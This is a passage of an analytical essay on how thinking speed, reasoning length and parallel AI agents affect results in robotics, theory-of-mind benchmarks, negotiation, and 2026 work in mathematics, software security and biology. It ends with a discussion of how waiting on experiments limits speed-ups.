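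Delay causes failures partly because the robot acts on an old image. In 200 milliseconds the plate moves 2 centimeters, and the robot has to place the bowl within a zone 3 centimeters wide. Dropping a package into a moving basket is easier because the opening is 12.2 centimeters wide. The robot also stopped moving while it waited for each new plan, which slowed its approach in the basket task by 34% at a 200-millisecond delay. Letting the arm continue its previous plan during the wait raised success from 48.5% to 81.5% without making the robot think faster.

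How often the robot updates its plan also matters. Suppose it carries out *H* actions from each plan, and the delay lasts *L* steps of 50 milliseconds. If it stops to wait for each plan, the images it acts on are on average (*H* − 1)/2 + *L* steps old. With five actions per plan and no delay, their average age is two steps, or 100 milliseconds. If the robot instead requests new plans continuously, each plan arrives *L* steps late and is used for the next *L* steps, so the average age is (3*L* − 1)/2 steps. With a delay of one step, that is 50 milliseconds. So a robot that thinks instantly but updates rarely can act on older information than a slower one that updates continuously. On a slightly faster plate, continuous updates with a 50-millisecond delay raised success from 51.5% to 70.0%.

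Wen and colleagues also simulated four realistic set-ups for the plate task, with the plate moving at 0.075 meters per second. The table shows the best success rate for each.

| Hardware and connection | Delay | Success |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 on a nearby server, by Wi-Fi | 38 ms | 95.0% |
| Computer on the robot | 73 ms | 84.5% |
| Shared H100 server, by 5G, at most five plans per second | 43 ms | 82.0% |
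| H100 in a distant data center | 218 ms | 41.5% |

The H100 is the most powerful chip in the table, but it gave the worst result when the network was slow. The shared server responded quickly but could not update each robot's plan often enough.

Reasoning before each movement adds to a robot's response time. *Unifying Perception and Action* (2025) reports response times of 168 to 244 milliseconds for a robot model that predicts future images before it acts, and 61 to 71 milliseconds for a faster design. A target moving at 0.1 meters per second travels about 2 centimeters during the slower response and less than 1 centimeter during the faster one. *DynamicVLA* (2026) reduces the effect of the delay by discarding the part of each plan that is out of date when it arrives, but the robot still can't respond to anything that happened after the image used for the plan was taken.

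Thinking longer and thinking faster are equivalent on a still image. In a moving scene, the answer becomes more out of date the longer the model thinks, so thinking faster keeps it more current. Experiments that only give a model more time to think will therefore miss much of what speed can do for a robot or a car.

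## Reasoning about other people's beliefs and intentions

A model can't observe beliefs and intentions directly, so it has to infer them from what people see, say and do. Part of this work is a series of small steps that depend on one another, and extra thinking should help with those steps. The rest depends on evidence, which is often sparse.

### Keeping track of who saw what

In a false-belief test, the test-taker must work out what someone believes after that person has missed a change in the world. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a story from HiToM, a set of these puzzles for language models. Five people are in a bathroom with a green pepper. Sophia puts it in a blue bottle and leaves, and then Jacob leaves. Lily moves the pepper to a green pantry and leaves. Lucas leaves next, and Alexander then moves the pepper to a blue suitcase.

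Jacob left before Lily moved the pepper out of the bottle, so he thinks it is still there. A second-order question is about what one person believes about another's belief, such as where Lily thinks Jacob thinks the pepper is. Lily was in the room when Jacob left, so she knows he missed the move. The answer is the bottle, although Lily thinks the pepper is in the pantry and it is actually in the suitcase.

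A program can solve such puzzles with an attendance list, whether or not people use an evolved module for them. It records who was present at each event, then ignores every event that anyone named in the question missed. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) describes memo, a programming language for reasoning about minds. A programmer combines terms such as "knows", "wants" and "chooses" to describe any number of people and layers of belief. The language supplies only the reasoning about minds, so a programmer who wants to predict how someone will walk through a maze still has to add that people can't walk through walls.

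A system reasoning about real people rarely has a complete list of what they have seen. When the evidence fits several states of mind equally well, more time may increase confidence without improving the judgment, as with first impressions of faces.

### Reasoning models on three tests

Gong and colleagues compared nine models on three tests. HiToM covers beliefs up to the fourth order, ToMATO the thoughts of people in a conversation, and ToMBench a broad range of mental states. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

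| Model | Reasons first | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 60.7 | 82.2 | 79.7 |
| o4-mini | Yes | 54.7 | 79.2 | 80.3 |
| o3 | Yes | 74.7 | 81.7 | 81.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 69.4 | 78.2 | 76.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 54.9 | 74.9 | 80.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 55.8 | 70.5 | 67.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 48.1 | 64.8 | 72.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | No | 58.6 | 73.2 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 68.0 | 71.4 | 77.5 |

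Within each family, reasoning models did better on ToMBench and worse on ToMATO, while results on HiToM were mixed. Only the Qwen3 rows compare the same model with reasoning on and off. Raising o3's reasoning effort from lowest to highest cut its HiToM score from 83.8% to 69.3% but hardly changed its scores on the other tests.

Gong and colleagues conclude that long deliberation harms this kind of reasoning because a model can't check its intermediate steps and drifts away from good first intuitions. A simpler explanation for some of the harm may be that, wherever they could, they limited a model's output to 2,048 tokens, or roughly 8,000 characters. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on HiToM cluster between 8,000 and 10,000 characters, so in many cases it may have reached the limit before it could answer. It scored 98.8% when asked where the object really was but only 19.6% on fourth-order questions,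 which take the most reasoning. DeepSeek-V3, which answers without long reasoning, scored 60.8% on those questions.

The limit could also explain why stopping sooner helped. Qwen3-8B's HiToM score rose from 48.1% to 70.6% when its thinking was cut off after at most 1,500 tokens and it had to answer. It scored 55.8% with no reasoning, so a moderate amount of thinking helped a lot. If the limit also covered o3's hidden reasoning, higher effort would have left more of its answers unfinished.

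The answer options also lowered accuracy when models used reasoning. The pepper question listed 15 possible containers, and models often generated justifications for one of them instead of following the events. Without options, DeepSeek-R1 rose from 54.9% to 69.1% and Qwen3-8B with reasoning from 48.1% to 62.9%, while Qwen3-8B without reasoning fell by about five points. Removing the options may also have shortened the reasoning enough to fit under the limit.

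Reasoning often changed which questions a model got right without much changing the total. Of 240 fourth-order questions, Qwen3-32B solved 58 both with and without reasoning, 49 only with reasoning and 39 only without it. If the model had used the better mode for each question, it would have solved 146, or 61%, compared with 45% when it always reasoned.

### What the averages hide

HiToM also has a flaw that affects every score on it. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) found that 95% of its questions can be answered by finding where the object was when the first person named in the question left, and ignoring everyone else. In the pepper story, this rule gives the right answer for what Jacob thinks Lily thinks, but the wrong one for what Lily thinks Jacob thinks. HiToM presumably has few questions of the second kind. Part of o3's decline could even come from working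 through every layer of belief and sometimes making a mistake, where a quick guess would have used the shortcut.

On another test, extra thinking had two large effects that canceled out. Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, used reworded versions of classic false-belief stories. In half of the belief questions, the character had missed a change and held a false belief. In the other half, the character's belief was true. These are the percentages that o3-mini answered correctly:

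| Effort | False belief | True belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 62.5 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| Medium | 90.5 | 38.5 | 64.5 |
| High | 99.5 | 28.5 | 64.0 |

With thinking, the model seems to have become much more likely to assume that a character was mistaken. That assumption is right in a typical false-belief test but wrong in the simpler stories, so the average hardly changed. The larger o1 had the same bias, but more effort raised its average from 67.8% to 73.0%.

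### Tracking several hypotheses

Kim and colleagues also developed a method, thought-tracing, that gives the extra thinking a fixed structure. A model goes through a story one event at a time and works out what a character could perceive. It then writes four hypotheses about what the character is thinking and rates how likely the character's next action would be under each, from about 90% to below 10%. Hypotheses that make the action more likely get more weight. When a few hold most of the weight, the method copies them and drops those with the least.

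Suppose a model gives equal weight to four hypotheses about someone searching a house. The person opens the fridge, an action that is 90%, 50%, 50% and 10% likely under the four hypotheses. Their weights change from 25% each to 45%, 25%, 25% and 5%. If the action were equally likely under all four, the weights would stay at 25%, however carefully the model worked.

On the reworded stories, GPT-4o's score rose from 59.5% to 67.0% with an ordinary chain of thought and to 76.0% with thought-tracing. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o1 wrote far more text but scored 68.3% and 73.0%, the latter at o1's highest effort. However, on questions about what someone searching a home believed and wanted, o1 scored up to 76.5%, while GPT-4o scored 69.0% with thought-tracing and a chain of thought combined.

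Much of the benefit came from tracking who saw what. Leaving out the perception step lowered GPT-4o's score on the reworded stories by 16.2 points, while weighting all hypotheses equally lowered it by 4.2. The method was weaker at inferring motives. When a character kept passing an object without picking it up, models often answered that the character wanted it, though people would infer the opposite.

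### Fewer careless mistakes

Thinking looked more helpful in a smaller study, *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026). De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn gave psychological tests to several models, including a Claude model with thinking on and off. Claude answered the classic first- and second-order false-belief stories perfectly in both modes. On a harder test with several layers of belief, it was right every time with thinking and 92% of the time without.

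The difference was larger on 14 questions that the researchers wrote by altering familiar puzzles. Claude earned 71% of the points with thinking and 50% without. In one question, Jake fills a shoebox with toys, closes it and labels it "nike shoes". Without thinking, Claude answered that Jake would believe the label he had just written. When asked why, it corrected itself. This supports the researchers' view that thinking makes a model more reliable at finding answers it could already reach, rather than giving it a new ability.

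Thinking didn't help with every alteration. In another story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is at school. Claude treated the story as a "classic false belief task" and predicted that Adu would look on the chest. But the flower seems to be in plain view, so Adu would probably see it on returning to the room. No model got any points on this question.

Fourteen questions are too few for a precise estimate. The paper also analyzes larger tests, but those results come from Kim and colleagues, so they are not independent evidence. The finding fits the result that Qwen3-8B did best with a moderate amount of thinking, since these stories are short and a model can work through them quickly.

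### When "some" means "not all"

Understanding people also means noticing what they imply. "Some boys play" suggests that not all of them do, although the sentence would still be true if they all did. Linguists call this an implicature. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) varied how long models thought and asked them what a speaker meant. Thinking led 30 of 40 open models, as well as GPT-5, to read "some" or "or" more literally.

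As Qwen3-8B reasoned for longer, it interpreted "some" less literally at first and then much more literally. It inferred "not all" from "some" 35.8% of the time with no reasoning, 52.0% after the first 128 tokens of reasoning and 1.1% by the end. It seems to have identified the ordinary meaning and then rejected it on logical grounds. Neither reading is strictly wrong, but an assistant that takes "some of the tests failed" to allow that all of them did has probably misunderstood the speaker.

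Thinking had the opposite effect where the meaning depended on context. If someone answers "I wore gloves" to the question "Did you leave fingerprints?", a listener has to work out that the answer is no. On one set of indirect answers, thinking raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 17.5 points. The effect also varied by model. Thinking made DeepSeek-V4 read "some" less literally, but whether it made Claude Sonnet 4.6 more or less literal depended on the answer format.

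### Coordinating with a partner

In a conversation, each side has to respond to someone who is also making guesses about them. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple version of this with 14 models and 1,260 games. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same list of four words, and try to pick the same word without communicating.

Suppose a baker and a gardener try to choose the same word from "oven", "soil", "herbs" and "time". If each knows the other's profession, "herbs" is the natural choice because it relates to both. If only the baker knows, the baker should pick "soil", since the gardener has no reason to think of baking. If neither knows, both should choose "time", a common word unrelated to either job.

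Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always chose as expected in the first two situations. When neither player knew the other's job, it struggled unless the prompt told it to consider what its partner knew. Most other models did badly even when only one player lacked this information, often because the informed player overlooked that the other didn't have it. Prompting models to reason reduced lucky matches, but only the most capable models coordinated more successfully as a result. Gemini wrote the word lists, which may have helped it, and each model played only ten games for every combination of situation and prompt.

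### Negotiation

The computational account predicted that speed would help with negotiation, which involves searching through offers and replies. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between models in which only the buyer knew the demand for a product. The strongest models took longer to agree than the weakest, averaging 3.25 rounds instead of 2.75, but captured 98.9% of the possible profit instead of 91.0%. Liang and Xu suggest that the stronger models used the extra rounds to search for better contracts. Across all the models, delay then cost 21% to 34% of the possible profit, depending on how patient the two sides were. Because the comparison is between different models, it doesn't show what extra thinking would do for any one of them.

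In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 0.402 as a buyer with high reasoning and 0.354 without reasoning. Most of the improvement came from closing more deals (91.8% instead of 84.4%), and the prices it obtained were only slightly better. A 30-billion-parameter model trained on bargaining beat much larger reasoning models.

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), negotiating agents that received their partner's preferences described them accurately and early in their reasoning, but did not reliably get better deals. They often gave the partner something it valued without asking for enough in return. The opening offers influenced the final agreement more than the two sides' preferences did. When the agents had to spell out a trade before each offer, their moves looked more strategic, but the final deals were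 no more efficient.

*CLASHarness* (2026) also reports mixed results for newer models on computer tasks in which agents come into conflict. Going from low to high effort raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate by 7.0 points. Claude Opus 5 gained 1.7 points and GPT-5.6 Luna gained 0.3, both small enough to be due to chance. These tasks also require skill with software, so the results are only indirect evidence about understanding others.

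None of these experiments measures the value of a quick reply. A thousand tokens of thinking take 20 seconds at 50 tokens per second, which is an awkward pause in a conversation. At 750 tokens per second they take 1.3 seconds, so a faster model could plan each reply without an awkward pause. Liang and Xu's negotiation game doesn't capture this advantage because it penalizes extra rounds rather than elapsed time.

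Parallel capacity lets a system hold many conversations at once. Liang and Xu report that Walmart uses AI agents to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, and note that automation can reach suppliers that would be too costly to deal with one by one. A system can also learn by comparing many conversations. If it tried two persuasive messages on a thousand people, it could learn which works better on average, but not what the next person wants.

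### Why more thinking often helps so little

Missing information may explain why people often misjudge each other; for example, they tell lies from truths only slightly better than chance. But it can't explain failures on false-belief stories, which contain every event a solver needs, and it doesn't fit the negotiators who knew their partner's preferences and still did no better. To test the explanation, researchers could ask models to predict what someone will do, first from ordinary evidence and then with a reliable account of what the person knows and wants. If longer thinking helps only in the second case, missing information was limiting the predictions in the first.

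The evidence for unsuitable training is stronger. Zhong and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on OpenToM, a set of stories in which they had found no shortcuts. The model scored 46.4% before training, 78.7% after training to answer directly and 89.1% after training to reason first. Reasoning's advantage over ordinary training on correct answers came almost entirely from second-order questions, where it scored about ten points higher. It had no advantage on first-order questions.

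On ToMATO, which also passed the check for shortcuts, training with reasoning beat the same training without it by about three points. In Gong and colleagues' comparison, general reasoning models had all done worse on ToMATO than their non-reasoning counterparts. So thinking can help with this kind of question once a model has been trained on it. The skill carried over only partly from one test to another, however, as training with reasoning on OpenToM alone raised the ToMATO score from 67.5% to 70.4%.

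Training may also teach habits that interfere with this kind of reasoning. In one family of models that Kou and colleagues examined, the share of "not all" readings given without any thinking fell from 75.6% to 39.7% after training on examples of reasoning. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) attributes failures in negotiation partly to training that rewards agreeableness. A direct test would give two copies of a model equal amounts of training, one on mathematics and the other on social problems, and compare their return curves on unfamiliar social tasks.

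Flawed tests account for some of the confusing results. Zhong and colleagues found shortcuts in four of the eight sets they examined. Other tests have doubtful answers. When Kim and colleagues had 510 people recheck 600 stories from a popular test, only 249 of the stories reached more than 90% agreement. One ToMBench question is why one child smiles at another while the two watch others play. A model that reasoned before seeing the options guessed that the two were agreeing to go to the park, which is plausible but not among the choices.

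Researchers could measure how much of the problem comes from the tests by repeating the o3 experiment with new stories, equal numbers of true and false beliefs, no answer options and enough room to finish. If accuracy then rose with effort, the earlier decline would reflect the test more than social reasoning. If accuracy still fell, training would be the likelier cause, since each story would contain all the necessary facts.

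## What deployed AI systems have achieved with speed and numbers

In 2026 AI systems solved famous mathematical problems, reported thousands of possible security flaws and searched DNA databases for new enzymes. None of this work was designed to measure the value of speed. Models improved during the year while their makers ran more copies for longer, so each case allows only a rough estimate of how much the extra thinking contributed.

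### Mathematics

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open mathematical problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 fell in the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of results from AI systems and from people who relied heavily on them. That is more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, when the record for a single year was four.

Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. djbinder therefore found no support for the idea that fast machines succeed mainly by trying examples until one disproves a conjecture.

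On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. It has disclosed roughly how much computation they took. According to *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026), a single model produced the papers, mostly from one standard prompt, after trying about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that each result took an average of three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation, which it very roughly estimates at 1 to 20 million tokens, costing $100 to $1,000. The papers solve 63% of the 372 problems completely and special cases of another 27%.

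The successful attempts took three hours on average. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) points out that OpenAI has not released data on the problems its model failed to solve. If each failure also took three hours, the whole run used 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours per solution. The attempts would have taken 500 days in sequence, but OpenAI had its results within weeks, so it must have run many in parallel.

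Parallel capacity explains how OpenAI got through so many problems, but not why any single attempt succeeded. A person thinking aloud nonstop at 2.5 words per second would need between 83 and 1,700 hours, or between two working weeks and most of a working year, to say as much as the model wrote for an average result. The conversion is crude, because people do much of their thinking without words. Still, specialists had failed for decades to solve some of these problems, so the model can't have succeeded merely by thinking about them for longer than people had. It probably thought about them better, perhaps because it knew methods from more fields than any one person does.

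At least one result took much more work. The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeros of a function, and these zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spaced. One of the October papers proved that there are no zeros in a quarter of the region where they might have been. OpenAI says this proof did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it used far more than three hours of computation.

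In September, OpenAI used AI agents to solve the Navier-Stokes problem, which asks whether the smooth motion of a fluid can break down, with speeds that grow without limit. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours and wrote roughly 130 billion tokens. Each agent averaged about 41 tokens per second, which is an ordinary speed for a large model. Almost all of the extra thinking came from running many agents in parallel, since a single agent working at the same rate would have needed about a century to write as much.

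The agents sent one another 2.7 million messages, or one for every 48,000 tokens they wrote, so they seem to have worked separately most of the time. OpenAI has not reported a run with 100 or 1,000 agents on the same problem, so it is unclear whether the job needed so many. Nearly 100 agents had earlier settled a related question about the Euler equations in about 50 hours, but OpenAI chose that question because it was somewhat easier.

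According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem*, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, used a language model to solve three closely related problems in a month. OpenAI took the same broad approach, which Buckmaster said almost nobody else was working on. Finding a promising approach may have mattered as much as the number of agents, just as narrowing the options in a search can help more than a large speed-up.

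In November, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's account, quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a similar division of work. Alpöge chose the setting in which to combine two existing ideas, and Claude then moved ahead much faster than Alpöge could. Others confirmed the result quickly by running the proof through Lean, a program that checks every step. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* puts the shortest version so far at 76,000 lines of code.

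A proof can also pass Lean without answering the intended question. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* describes Left to Solve, a website where people lend their AI agents to work on open problems. Within days of its launch in late November, hundreds of agents had produced 2,616 solutions that passed Lean. Some prove a mistranslated version of the problem, so the original is still open. Many of the others settle minor questions about number sequences.

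According to the computational account, speed should help less with choosing worthwhile questions than with answering them. The 2026 results can't test this, because people had already posed the problems. Many mathematicians nonetheless worry about this gap. After the Navier-Stokes result, 28 Fields Medal winners warned in an open letter that AI companies might close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or questions. Hindustan Times reports that more than 8,000 colleagues have since signed the letter.

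### Software flaws found and fixed

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to find security flaws in important software with its Mythos models. Much of this software is open source, which means that anyone can read the code, and often a few volunteers maintain it. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for the open-source part of the project. These are the figures for November 2:

| Stage | Number |
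|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The first figure counts candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as distinct crashes or suspected flaws that Claude found, before anyone has examined them. The stages overlap only in part because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers, and it warns that these may include false alarms.

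The project's main critic, the security firm VulnCheck, counts only 217 fixes in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that Anthropic's total of 629 includes every flaw for which the maintainers have published a fix, whether or not they answered the report, while 217 is the number marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells its own vulnerability data. Even by the larger count, maintainers have patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them and fewer than 2% of the candidates.

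Finding more flaws has not led to a matching rise in fixes. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted 26,153 findings in early September, 202 of them marked as fixed. Over the next two months, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings, but the number marked as fixed rose by only 15. Duplicates rose from 2 to about 1,670. Garrity's explanation is that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to discover and fix the same flaw.

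People have to check most of the findings. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it is "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings." When maintainers do the checking, they can spend much of their time on false alarms. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, examined 34 reports from Anthropic. He judged that 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones, while nine were still undecided.

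Security research is therefore harder to check automatically than it looks. A program can confirm that an input crashes another program, but deciding whether an attacker could exploit the crash, and how much harm that could do, takes judgment about how people use the software. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as critical or high in severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

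Careful checking seems to help. KIberblick runs a much smaller AI search and verifies each finding before reporting it. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. The comparison is loose because the projects differ and a few maintainers can handle 120 reports more easily than thousands.

A company that employs people to fix its own code can also keep up with the vulnerabilities AI finds. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities* reports that Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser. That was more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

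The Mozilla figures suggest that much of the progress came from a better model. By running many copies of that model in parallel, Anthropic then applied it to more than 1,000 open-source projects within months, which no small team of experts could have done. To measure how much of the progress came from the better model, Mozilla would have to run both models on the same version of Firefox with the same amount of computation.

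### The search by 950 agents

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had found a new enzyme system by searching DNA databases for 21 hours. The system resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defense system that biologists use to edit genes. A database search is easy to divide among agents, so together they completed nearly 20,000 hours of work in those 21 hours, which would have taken one agent more than two years.

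How much the agents contributed is in dispute. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026) that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them.

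How much the number of agents mattered depends on how much guidance they had. If they started with no idea where to look, they did in a day what would have taken one agent years. If someone pointed them to a promising group of enzymes, a few dozen agents might have found the same system almost as quickly. Anthropic could test this by repeating the search with 10, 100 and 950 agents and recording every hint they received.

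Even an unaided discovery would have been only a first step, because in early October nobody knew what the enzymes do. Biologists have to find that out through laboratory work, which more agents can't do for them.

### Work without a quick check

The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and had people grade the results. According to Epoch's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), no model met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center.

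The mistakes Epoch describes suggest that more speed alone would not have fixed the work. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts, and a faster model that did the same would only have finished sooner. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, so having them produce many drafts and choose the best might not help much either.

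*TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), tests this kind of choice directly. A model reads two proposals for AI safety research and must pick the one experts preferred. On 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing on so few pairs would typically score within about five points of 50%, so the best model's advantage over chance is uncertain. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026), Sarah Wang reran the test in November with three newer models. Two scored near chance and one below it. These results show no improvement in judging research proposals during the months in which AI systems solved dozens of famous problems.

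Forecasting does not fit this pattern. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). In a separate contest described in Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), ten professional forecasters led the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The spring contest was similarly close, but a year before it the professionals had led by 20 points.

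A forecast can't be checked when it is made, but its outcome is known within weeks or months, so developers can compare methods on thousands of past questions with known answers. Speed also lets a forecaster read more news before the deadline. The tie does not show how much more the bots could gain from speed, since forecasting is partly limited by the information available.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. The contrast between mathematics and Epoch's tasks supports this view. So does Defector's account of an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens without getting a realistic quantum theory of gravity. That is 20 to 400 times the estimate for an average result in the October release. Forecasting suggests that the important distinction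 may be between tasks that eventually get feedback, even months later, and tasks that never do.

Part of the gap comes from how people count success. OpenAI's model left more than 90% of its 4,000 problems unsolved, but the run was still a historic success because mathematicians can ignore the failures and keep the proofs. An employer who assigns a report needs that particular report to be good. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on Epoch's tasks and may have been closer to success on them than OpenAI's model was on a typical open problem, but it met Epoch's standard on none of them.

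### Separating speed from training

When answers are easy to check, a solver can pick out a correct one and a developer can train a model on it. This training makes the model better at mathematics even when it answers quickly, and can also increase how much it gains from more thinking. Models get less practice at judging research proposals because these, like the legal arguments in Narayanan's example, are hard to mark in bulk.

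Fast progress on checkable tasks does not show how much speed contributed, because the progress could come from better training, more thinking, or making many attempts and keeping one that passes. After the Riemann proof, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that the methods behind it would "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", in a comment that thezvi quotes. His prediction fits any of the three explanations. Researchers have measured how much search a given amount of training can replace in games, but no comparable figures exist for mathematical research.

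OpenAI could measure the benefit of extra thinking by running the same model that produced the October results on all 4,000 problems with twenty minutes of computation each, then three hours, then thirty hours, and comparing how many it solves. At each level, OpenAI could also compare one long chain of thought with many shorter attempts that use the same number of tokens in total, to separate the effect of serial speed from that of parallel capacity.

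Epoch could do the same with its staff tasks, as long as graders did not know how long the model had worked on each answer. It would help to have the model write ten drafts at every level, then have the model and a staff member each pick the best. If the staff member's picks improved with more drafts and the model's did not, the extra computation would be producing better work that the model fails to pick.

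Even then, mathematics might have the steeper curve only because developers had trained the model to think about it at length. Testing the model on a newly invented puzzle with exact rules and an automatic checker would help settle this, because the model would not have practiced that puzzle, although some of its general training would still carry over. If its results rose steeply with more attempts, being able to check answers would be valuable even without specific training. If they stayed flat until the developer trained it on similar puzzles, much of the apparent benefit of speed in mathematics would depend on practice.

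## Work that has to wait for the outside world

A project that takes 100 days might consist of 60 days of thinking and 40 days of waiting for tests, deliveries and other people. If the thinking goes a thousand times faster, it takes under an hour and a half, but the project still takes about 40 days, so it finishes only 2.5 times faster. Thinking ten times faster would cut the total to 46 days, so a further hundredfold speed-up saves only about six days.

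This applies Amdahl's law to a whole project, on the assumption that the fast thinker waits as often and as long as the slow one did. Much of the debate about fast AI is over that assumption. The evidence is mostly models and thought experiments, because nobody has run a large project with staff who think a thousand times faster.

### The speed explosion

The boldest forecast leaves out any time spent waiting for the outside world. The AI researcher Solomonoff (1985) set out the argument in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, and the philosopher Chalmers (2010) restates it in *The Singularity*. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI systems as capable as people take over the design work. After the first doubling, the designers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4, speed would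 grow without limit within four years.

Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics rule out infinite speed, but thinks the human brain is probably nowhere near the physical limit. He also notes that this speed explosion could happen without an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one, and vice versa.

The total time for endless doublings in speed stays finite only if every part of the work speeds up. Suppose each two-year cycle begins as 18 months of design and six months of manufacturing, and each doubling halves design time but leaves manufacturing time unchanged. Ten doublings, or a thousandfold increase, then take eight years instead of the four they would take if manufacturing sped up too. After that, speed doubles about every six months, which is four times the old pace but still steady exponential growth with no explosion.

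### Thinkism and the replies to it

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. In "Thinkism", a 2008 post on his blog *The Technium*, he argues that nobody could work out how cells age just by reading and thinking about all the existing research. Experiments on living things take days, months or years because cell metabolism sets the pace. Physicists a thousand times smarter would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations can run fast, but someone has to test them against the real process, which runs at its own pace.

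Kelly expects AI to speed up science, perhaps significantly, so the dispute is about how much the waiting can shrink. *Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, lists four ways to shorten it: running experiments faster, making them smaller and more efficient, running them in parallel, and choosing better ones. One laboratory machine already tests 1,536 compounds at different doses in a single cycle, using 23 nanoliters of each.

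Suppose the 40 days of waiting in the example consist of ten four-day experiments, and each result determines which experiment comes next. If better choices make five experiments enough, the project takes 20 days. Running the experiments in parallel is harder, because nobody knows in advance which ones the project will need. If each experiment has two possible results, covering every possible sequence takes 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 experiments. The project would then finish in four days, but it would need about a hundred times as many experiments. A fast thinker could reduce that number by ruling out unlikely sequences beforehand.

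*Think Twice* also argues that people often overlook what they could already have worked out. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to build a hot-air balloon, yet the first recorded flight came in 1783. Such cases show that more thought would sometimes have been enough, but we know about them only because someone eventually had the idea, so we can't use them to estimate how many of today's open problems are like this. A study in which half the people recognized Napoleon in a picture of 6 by 7 pixels is weaker evidence, because they had presumably seen his portrait before, so much of the information came from memory.

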